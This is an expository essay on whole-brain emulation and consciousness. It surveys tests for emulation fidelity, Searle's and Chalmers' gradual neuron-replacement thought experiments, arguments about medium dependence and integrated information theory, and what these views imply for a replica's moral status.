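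The same method could produce a hardware benchmark. Builders could add biological detail until the scores stopped approaching the original's, then report how much computation that version used. This would avoid scaling up an estimate from one part, and a wide range of tasks would make it harder to overlook a region that needs an unusually detailed model. But the scores might stop improving because the tests are insensitive, or because every version leaves out the same mechanism.

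The proposal has no agreed set of tests and no pass marks. A reasonable pass mark would allow for how much a person's own scores vary from day to day, much like the noise ceiling for a neuron. Even then, a perfect emulation would fail some tests by chance. If it took 100 independent tests, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing each one, it would pass them all less than 1 per cent of the time, so the builders would have to judge the whole pattern of scores.

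The tests of neural activity need recordings to compare the emulation with, and nobody can record every spike in a human brain. Builders might have to use typical human recordings, which can't show whether the emulation matches the particular person being emulated. The behavioural tests are easier to give to the original person, but becoming an emulation might change someone's personality and goals. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest testing soon after the emulation starts, before the new circumstances have had much time to change the person.

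Moore's problem remains, since different emulations could pass any finite set of tests and later behave differently. Linssen and Koene accept this limit and call even a comprehensive set "necessary, but not sufficient". They also want the emulation to copy the brain's internal mechanisms, partly so that it behaves correctly in situations missing from the data. The simulated zebrafish gives some reason to think this structural assumption would help, but it depends on an accurate scan. Linssen and Koene point out that a reconstruction that misses synapses could erase or distort memories.

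Behaviour alone provides too little information to repair such errors. Meister told Open Philanthropy that people produce about 10 to 40 bits a second when they type, speak or play the piano. At 40 bits a second, 80 years of continuous output would be about $10^{11}$ bits, or a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Many synapses may be redundant, since Meister thinks the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same quantity reliably. But if an emulation had forgotten a childhood holiday, an examiner still couldn't tell from its answers which synapses were missing.

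## Replacing every neuron in a person's brain

Suppose engineers could build a perfect replica of any neuron, and surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time until none of the originals was left. If every replica responded to every signal as its original would have, the whole system would behave as her brain would have, and no behavioural test could detect the surgery. Philosophers have argued since at least 1980 about whether she would still have a mind.

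### Speech without meaning

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that no computer could understand language merely by running a program. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow a program's instructions by hand and produce sensible answers in Chinese without understanding them. Searle thought understanding depends on particular causal powers of the brain.

In *The 'causal power' of machines*, the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn (1980) took Searle's view to mean that two systems could have identical functions but differ in whether they understood anything. On this view, if more and more of your brain cells were replaced with chips that had the same inputs and outputs, you would keep talking as before, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn found this astonishing and offered the example as an objection to Searle. He asked which material was supposed to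 matter, from groups of cells down to elementary particles, and argued that engineers could simulate whichever level Searle chose in some other material. Searle could answer that a simulation of a causal power need not have that power, but he would still have to say which powers matter.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle later described a more frightening outcome, in a passage that Chalmers quotes in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). As the silicon spreads through a patient's brain, doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. His consciousness shrinks to nothing while his outward behaviour stays the same. Searle's patient knows what is happening but can't tell anyone, whereas Pylyshyn's patient might never realise that her words had lost their meaning.

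Searle did not claim that this would definitely happen. He also considered a patient who slowly became paralysed. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he left open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon chips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* draws a broader conclusion from his work, that minds must result from biological processes. Searle consistently held that the right behaviour does not guarantee a mind.

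### Fading qualia

David Chalmers argues that the right organisation does guarantee one. He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which the states change. In symbols,

$$s_i(t+1) = F_i\big(s_1(t), \dots, s_n(t),\, x(t)\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the state of component $i$ and $x$ is the input from outside. Two systems share an organisation if we can pair up their components and states so that the same rules hold for both, whatever the components are made of. The description has to be detailed enough to fix how the system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks that for a brain, describing each neuron is probably enough. His principle of organisational invariance states that two systems with the same organisation, in corresponding states, have the same experiences.

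Chalmers calls the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks, qualia. His fading qualia argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon system could have the same organisation as a conscious person but no experiences.
2. Engineers could replace the person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same jobs. This gives a series of systems, all with the same organisation, from the person to the silicon system. *This step assumes that isofunctional neurons are possible.*
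3. Along the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. It is unlikely to vanish suddenly, because replacing a single neuron would then switch off a whole field of experience.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences but still says and judges that they are vivid.
6. A conscious person who is thinking clearly can't be so wrong about their own experience. *This step assumes that experience cannot change this much without the subject noticing.*
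7. The silicon system therefore probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers imagines a person partway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe, at a basketball game. Joe talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. When people fall asleep, their ability to respond fades along with their experience, whereas Joe can still tell similar shades of red apart as well as anyone.

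Searle's trapped patient seems to avoid step 6, because he knows that his sight is failing. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support this knowledge. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before the surgery, when they supported ordinary beliefs about red objects, and Searle is unlikely to attribute the new belief to the chips. This reply is persuasive if a new belief requires some change in how the brain works, as most non-dualists would accept.

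Pylyshyn's case is harder to dismiss. If the patient's words lose their meaning as her experience fades, she may no longer fully believe that her experience is vivid, so she would be less mistaken about it. Chalmers assumes that Joe's judgements survive because the processes that produce them do, but Searle denies that preserving those processes is enough to preserve the judgements.

We also need a reason to trust Joe. We normally treat a person's reports as good evidence about their experience, but Joe's chips would make him say "bright red" whatever he experienced, because the engineers chose them to preserve his outputs. Someone who already disregards what the fully silicon system says about itself has no obvious reason to believe Joe. Some blind people sincerely deny that they are blind, so people can be badly wrong about their experience. Chalmers replies that these people's reasoning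 is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that good reasoning is enough to keep Joe's judgements about his experience accurate after engineers have rebuilt half his brain.

Step 4 may also be less secure than it looks. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle compares consciousness to a switch combined with a dimmer: a system is either conscious or not, but conscious systems vary in degree. If so, one replacement must end consciousness, but by then it might be so faint that very little is lost. This avoids a dramatic sudden loss, but it requires accepting that people like Joe are possible.

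### Dancing qualia

Even if the silicon system has experiences, it might see blue where the original person saw red. Joe's mistakes can't rule this out, since someone with swapped colours could still have vivid experiences and make all the usual distinctions. Chalmers therefore has a separate argument, which he considers stronger:

1. Suppose that a person and a silicon system have the same organisation, but one sees red and the other blue when they look at the same apple.
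2. Replace the person's neurons with chips, a tenth of the brain at a time. *This step also assumes that isofunctional neurons are possible.*
3. At least one of the ten replacements must make a noticeable difference to the colour, because ten unnoticeable differences would not add up to the difference between red and blue.
4. Build the silicon circuit for that tenth, install it beside the living one, and add a switch that puts either circuit in control.
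5. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the colour change back and forth.
6. The person says and judges nothing new, because both circuits do the same job.
7. Someone who was thinking clearly and paying attention would notice such a large change. *This step assumes that experience cannot change without the subject noticing.*
8. The two systems therefore probably see the same colour.

Chalmers chose a tenth to avoid a problem about identity. If the switch replaced half the brain, it might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. The argument doesn't rule out very small differences in experience, or differences at the edge of vision, where the person isn't paying attention. It also doesn't directly cover replicas that run at a different speed, such as the many existing brain simulations that run far slower than brains, because a slow circuit can't take over from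 a living one without disrupting the rest of the brain. Chalmers would slow the whole system down first, which leaves open whether a change in speed could itself change experience, though he thinks this unlikely.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, argue that Chalmers uses an ambiguous term. "Noticing a change" does need care, because it usually involves comparing the present with a memory. If the switched circuit also produces the colours in the woman's memories, then after the switch the apple would look blue, but her memory of it from a second earlier would seem blue too. She would find no mismatch, although her experience had changed. The assumption in step 7 is more plausible if she is aware of change in some more direct way, but it isn't clear that anyone is.

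Chalmers responds to such doubts by pointing out that the molecules in our brains change all the time. If experience depended on details that make no difference to function, the colours we experience might be changing right now, which he considers absurd. But our only evidence against this is that we don't notice any change, so a critic who denies that we would notice can accept that it might be happening.

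Performing the surgery would not settle the dispute, because both sides expect the woman to report a steady red. Chalmers thinks she would become even more convinced that function determines experience, but she would say so even if it did not.

### How much of a neuron a replica has to match

The chip in these arguments is far more capable than any artificial neuron yet built. It has tiny sensors for electrical signals and ions, a processor that calculates the response, and devices that release the right electrical and chemical outputs. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that a chip like this one would have to be more like a duplicate of the neuron to be a perfect equivalent. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has also argued that the material of living cells affects what they can do.

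Much of the case concerns chemistry. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta draws on Rosa Cao's description of how each neuron carries a set of chemical sensors, which depend on the shapes of particular proteins and how strongly they bind to other molecules. Many of the reactions that carry signals are also closely related to those that keep the cell alive. Cao includes glia, which support neurons and exchange chemical signals with them. Neuroscientists often leave these cells out of models because they don't fire spikes. An engineer could try to imitate all of this with other materials, but Chirimuuta sees no efficient way to do it except with the original chemistry.

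Chalmers anticipated part of this objection. If glia matter, he says, surgeons must replace them too. He also points out that neighbouring replicas can exchange digital signals, so chips need chemical inputs and outputs only where they meet living tissue. By the end of the surgery, the only such places are the brain's connections to the body.

The intermediate stages are much more demanding. If surgeons replaced half the neurons at random, about half of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would join a replica to a living cell. Replacing neighbours together would reduce that number, but some signals, like the worm's peptides, travel further than the next cell. As long as any living neuron can detect a peptide, the replicas may have to release it in the right amounts and at the right times. The finished silicon brain could therefore be easier to build than Joe's half-silicon, half-living one.

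None of this refutes organisational invariance. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle could be true even if only neurons, glia and similar cells can have the organisation that consciousness requires, in which case it would never apply to silicon. Chalmers accepts this, and says that if silicon can't do what neurons do, silicon systems are irrelevant to his claim. He has argued that a perfect replica of a brain would be conscious, and his critics mostly doubt that anyone could make one from other materials.

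One reply to the critics is that a replica only has to match the effects that matter. Nobody expects a chip to copy a neuron's weight or DNA sequence for their own sake. Brinz makes a similar point in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, where he counts a total artificial heart as a duplicate of a heart, though it isn't the same natural kind. Copying every causal power of a Chinese speaker's brain would also copy all her memories, which nobody needs in order to understand Chinese.

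It is hard to say which of a neuron's effects a replacement must reproduce. If they are the effects that matter to consciousness, we can't list them until we know what consciousness depends on, which is the question we started with. If they are the effects that influence behaviour, researchers can look for them by blocking a process and checking whether behaviour changes, but then we need a reason to think that consciousness depends on nothing else.

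Chalmers does use behaviour to choose his level of detail, because of his premise about noticing. If experience depended on something with no influence on behaviour, it could change without the person being able to react, which he finds implausible. His argument therefore isn't circular, but it depends on a premise that his opponents can reject.

Brinz leaves the choice of relevant effects to scientific models, so whether something counts as a duplicate depends on the model. He thinks analogue memristor chips could duplicate neural structures as very simple models describe them. The same chips would not count as duplicates under a model that included peptides. Researchers can test which model better predicts spikes, but it is harder to test which one includes everything that matters to experience, because they would have to rely on what the subject says, and a replica says the same as the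 original.

### Brain-like function in other materials

A replica could be possible in principle but far too expensive to build or run. Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system is known to do, and that people could implement in a fundamentally different material with resources they could realistically have. Otherwise the system is practically medium dependent.

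Artificial neural networks meet the condition about resources, but they lack too many of the abilities of the brain areas they model. A description of every molecule might be complete, but would take an enormous amount of computation. For scale, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain model that includes metabolism would take $10^{25}$ FLOP/s. Chirimuuta thinks the brain probably has no description that is both complete and practical to implement in another material.

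Her main argument is about evolution and energy. She compares two ways of signalling with an arm. If the arm can only be up or down, it sends one bit. If an observer can distinguish 16 angles, the same arm sends

$$\log_2 16 = 4\ \text{bits}.$$

The code based on angles uses more of what the arm can do, but it is easier to misread and won't work with an object that can't be held at different angles. Digital computers, by contrast, ignore most of the physical properties of their parts, which makes them precise and easy to reprogram but wastes much of what the parts could do.

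Large brains are useful to animals but need a lot of energy. Chirimuuta argues that brains therefore evolved to use as many properties of living cells as possible. According to research she cites, most of the brain's signalling uses local chemical reactions that take little energy, and neurons use spikes, which take much more, only for messages that have to travel far or arrive at a precise time. A copy made from a material without the same chemistry would need far more energy to do what the cells do.

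This is a good reason to expect the brain to be efficient, but it gives less support to the idea that another material would be inefficient. Evolution had to work with living cells, while engineers can use materials that no animal could grow and whose own physical properties can be used efficiently. Many of the chemical details may also keep the cell alive or save energy without changing what the person can do. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists haven't settled how much detail a model can omit, and mentions a highly simplified model of the cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

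Her argument also concerns all of the brain's cognitive capacities together. A machine that performs a particular human task in its own way may need none of the brain's chemistry. The cost of the surgery doesn't affect Chalmers's argument, which requires only that the laws of nature permit it. But the cost does affect whether anyone will ever have to decide how to treat a person who has had the surgery.

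### Different networks with the same outputs

Gradual replacement preserves the brain's network, because each replica takes the place of one neuron. An engineer who cared only about the outputs could replace the network itself. Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, describes a recurrent network by

$$h_t = \sigma(W_H h_{t-1} + W_I x_t), \qquad o_t = W_T h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $o_t$ is the output and $h_t$ lists the activities of the hidden units between them. Each $W$ is a table of connection strengths, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. It is possible to build another network with different hidden units and connections that always gives the same outputs.

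A small example shows how. Take two networks, each with hidden units $a$ and $b$ that start at zero, and let the output be their average. In one network, each unit feeds back only to itself:

$$a_t = \sigma(0.5\,a_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad b_t = \sigma(0.5\,b_{t-1} + x_t)$$

In the other, each unit feeds the other one:

$$a_t = \sigma(0.5\,b_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad b_t = \sigma(0.5\,a_{t-1} + x_t)$$

Since $a$ and $b$ are always equal, the two networks give the same output for every input. If an experimenter briefly increased $a$ in both networks, their outputs would still match. The experimenter would have to record the individual units to see that the disturbance stays in $a$ in one network and passes back and forth between $a$ and $b$ in the other.

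Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. In the network without cross-connections, $a$ and $b$ never affect each other, so the pair has no integrated information. The cross-connected pair can have some. On this theory, one brain-sized network could be conscious while another with the same outputs was not.

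Functionalists of the kind Ganesh defends see no difference, because they look only at the role each internal state plays in turning inputs into outputs. Ganesh borrows an example from Hanson and Walker, a tollbooth controller with eight states that engineers could build with or without feedback. The state 100 in one version leads to the same later behaviour as the state 111 in the other, so these functionalists count them as the same functional state.

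Chalmers's position depends on how finely the two small networks are described. If $a$ and $b$ are separate components, the networks have different organisations, and his arguments don't show that they would share experiences. If the pair is a single component, the organisations are the same, and this coarser description is still detailed enough to determine the behaviour.

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel have used such examples to argue that many theories of consciousness are in trouble. Suppose researchers infer a person's experience from what she reports, while a theory predicts it from what happens inside her. Let $e$ be the experience they infer, and let $P$ and $P'$ be the sets of experiences that the theory allows for two networks with the same reports. If

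$$P \cap P' = \varnothing,$$

then $e$ can't belong to both sets, so the theory is wrong about at least one of the networks, provided the reports are accurate.

Ganesh replies that swapping the networks is a problem only for theories whose predictions change. A theory based purely on functional roles makes the same prediction for both networks, so the swap can't refute it. He proves this for a broad class of functionalist theories. But these theories avoid refutation only because they already treat such networks as equivalent, so avoiding it isn't evidence that the networks have the same experiences.

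A defender of integrated information theory can instead deny that both reports are accurate. Searle gives a reason to take this seriously. He bases his belief that his dog is conscious on its appropriate behaviour and on seeing that its eyes, ears and skin produce that behaviour much as his own do. He imagines scientists finding a feature, $x$, of the human brain whose removal always causes unconsciousness and whose restoration brings consciousness back. They could then look for $x$ in snakes or mites without relying on behaviour alone. If $x$ turned out to be a high level of integrated information, a network without it might report experiences that it didn't have.

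Functionalists can answer that such experiments wouldn't isolate $x$. Removing $x$ from a brain would also change what the brain does, since an unconscious person stops responding. The loss of function might therefore explain the loss of consciousness. To separate the effects of losing $x$ from those of losing function, researchers would need a brain that lost $x$ and kept working normally. The person would say that she was still conscious, and the two sides would disagree about whether to believe her. Functionalists complain that no report could then count against integrated information theory. The theory's defenders can reply that tests on ordinary people support it well enough to trust its predictions about unusual brains.

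The dispute matters to the woman in the thought experiment if the engineers, having replaced every neuron with a chip, then move the whole system onto one ordinary computer that calculates each neuron's activity in turn. Chalmers considers an extreme version, in which a single worker does the job of every neuron and keeps records on paper. He thinks this system would still have experiences if it preserved the right causal organisation, though the worker would not share them. Under integrated information theory, experience depends on how the parts of the physical machine affect one another, and those interactions may be nothing like the connections between neurons.

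Some functionalists may object to the computer too. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls a mind "enbrained" to the degree that particular pieces of hardware are dedicated to its main functions. A mind running on separate chips would be highly enbrained, whereas an ordinary computer uses the same processor for one neuron after another and may move their stored states around its memory. Shiller distinguishes functionalists who look for the right pattern wherever it occurs from those who first require a coherent physical system whose parts play the right roles. The second group could accept the chips and reject the computer, although both give the same outputs.

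### Moral status

Suppose a being matters morally if it can have experiences, especially painful ones. If Chalmers is right, the woman matters as much after the surgery as before, and a perfect replica of her brain built from scratch would matter just as much. A test that would hurt her would also hurt the replica, and switching it off for good might be as serious as killing her.

If Searle is right that behaviour doesn't guarantee a mind, the surgery might kill her without anyone realising, because her behaviour would stay the same. If she ended up like his trapped patient, she would be suffering and unable to ask for help. Surgeons couldn't rule out either outcome by asking her how she felt, so they would need independent evidence about which physical processes produce consciousness.

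The objections from Cao and Chirimuuta have less direct moral implications. If a replacement had to be very like a neuron to match one, a successful replica would probably be a kind of living cell, and few people would doubt that a brain made of such cells mattered. Chalmers's argument wouldn't apply to a silicon system that matched the brain only roughly. Gradual replacement would then give us no reason to think the system had experiences, but that wouldn't show that it lacked them.

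Under integrated information theory, a replica's moral status could depend on its hardware. Moving it from a network of separate chips to an ordinary computer might end its experiences without changing anything it said. Functionalists who care only about the pattern would consider the move harmless, but those who require dedicated parts might not.

The mind at the end of the surgery may no longer be hers. Shiller attributes to Peter Unger the view that people survive only as long as the physical basis of their core mental capacities continues. Other philosophers hold a similar view about the basis of consciousness alone. Gradual replacement has a better claim to preserve that basis than scanning a brain and building a copy, because the brain keeps working throughout, but none of the original neurons remain. If Unger's view implies that she died along the way, the surgery has replaced her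 with someone who has her memories, and that person's moral status would not make up for her death.
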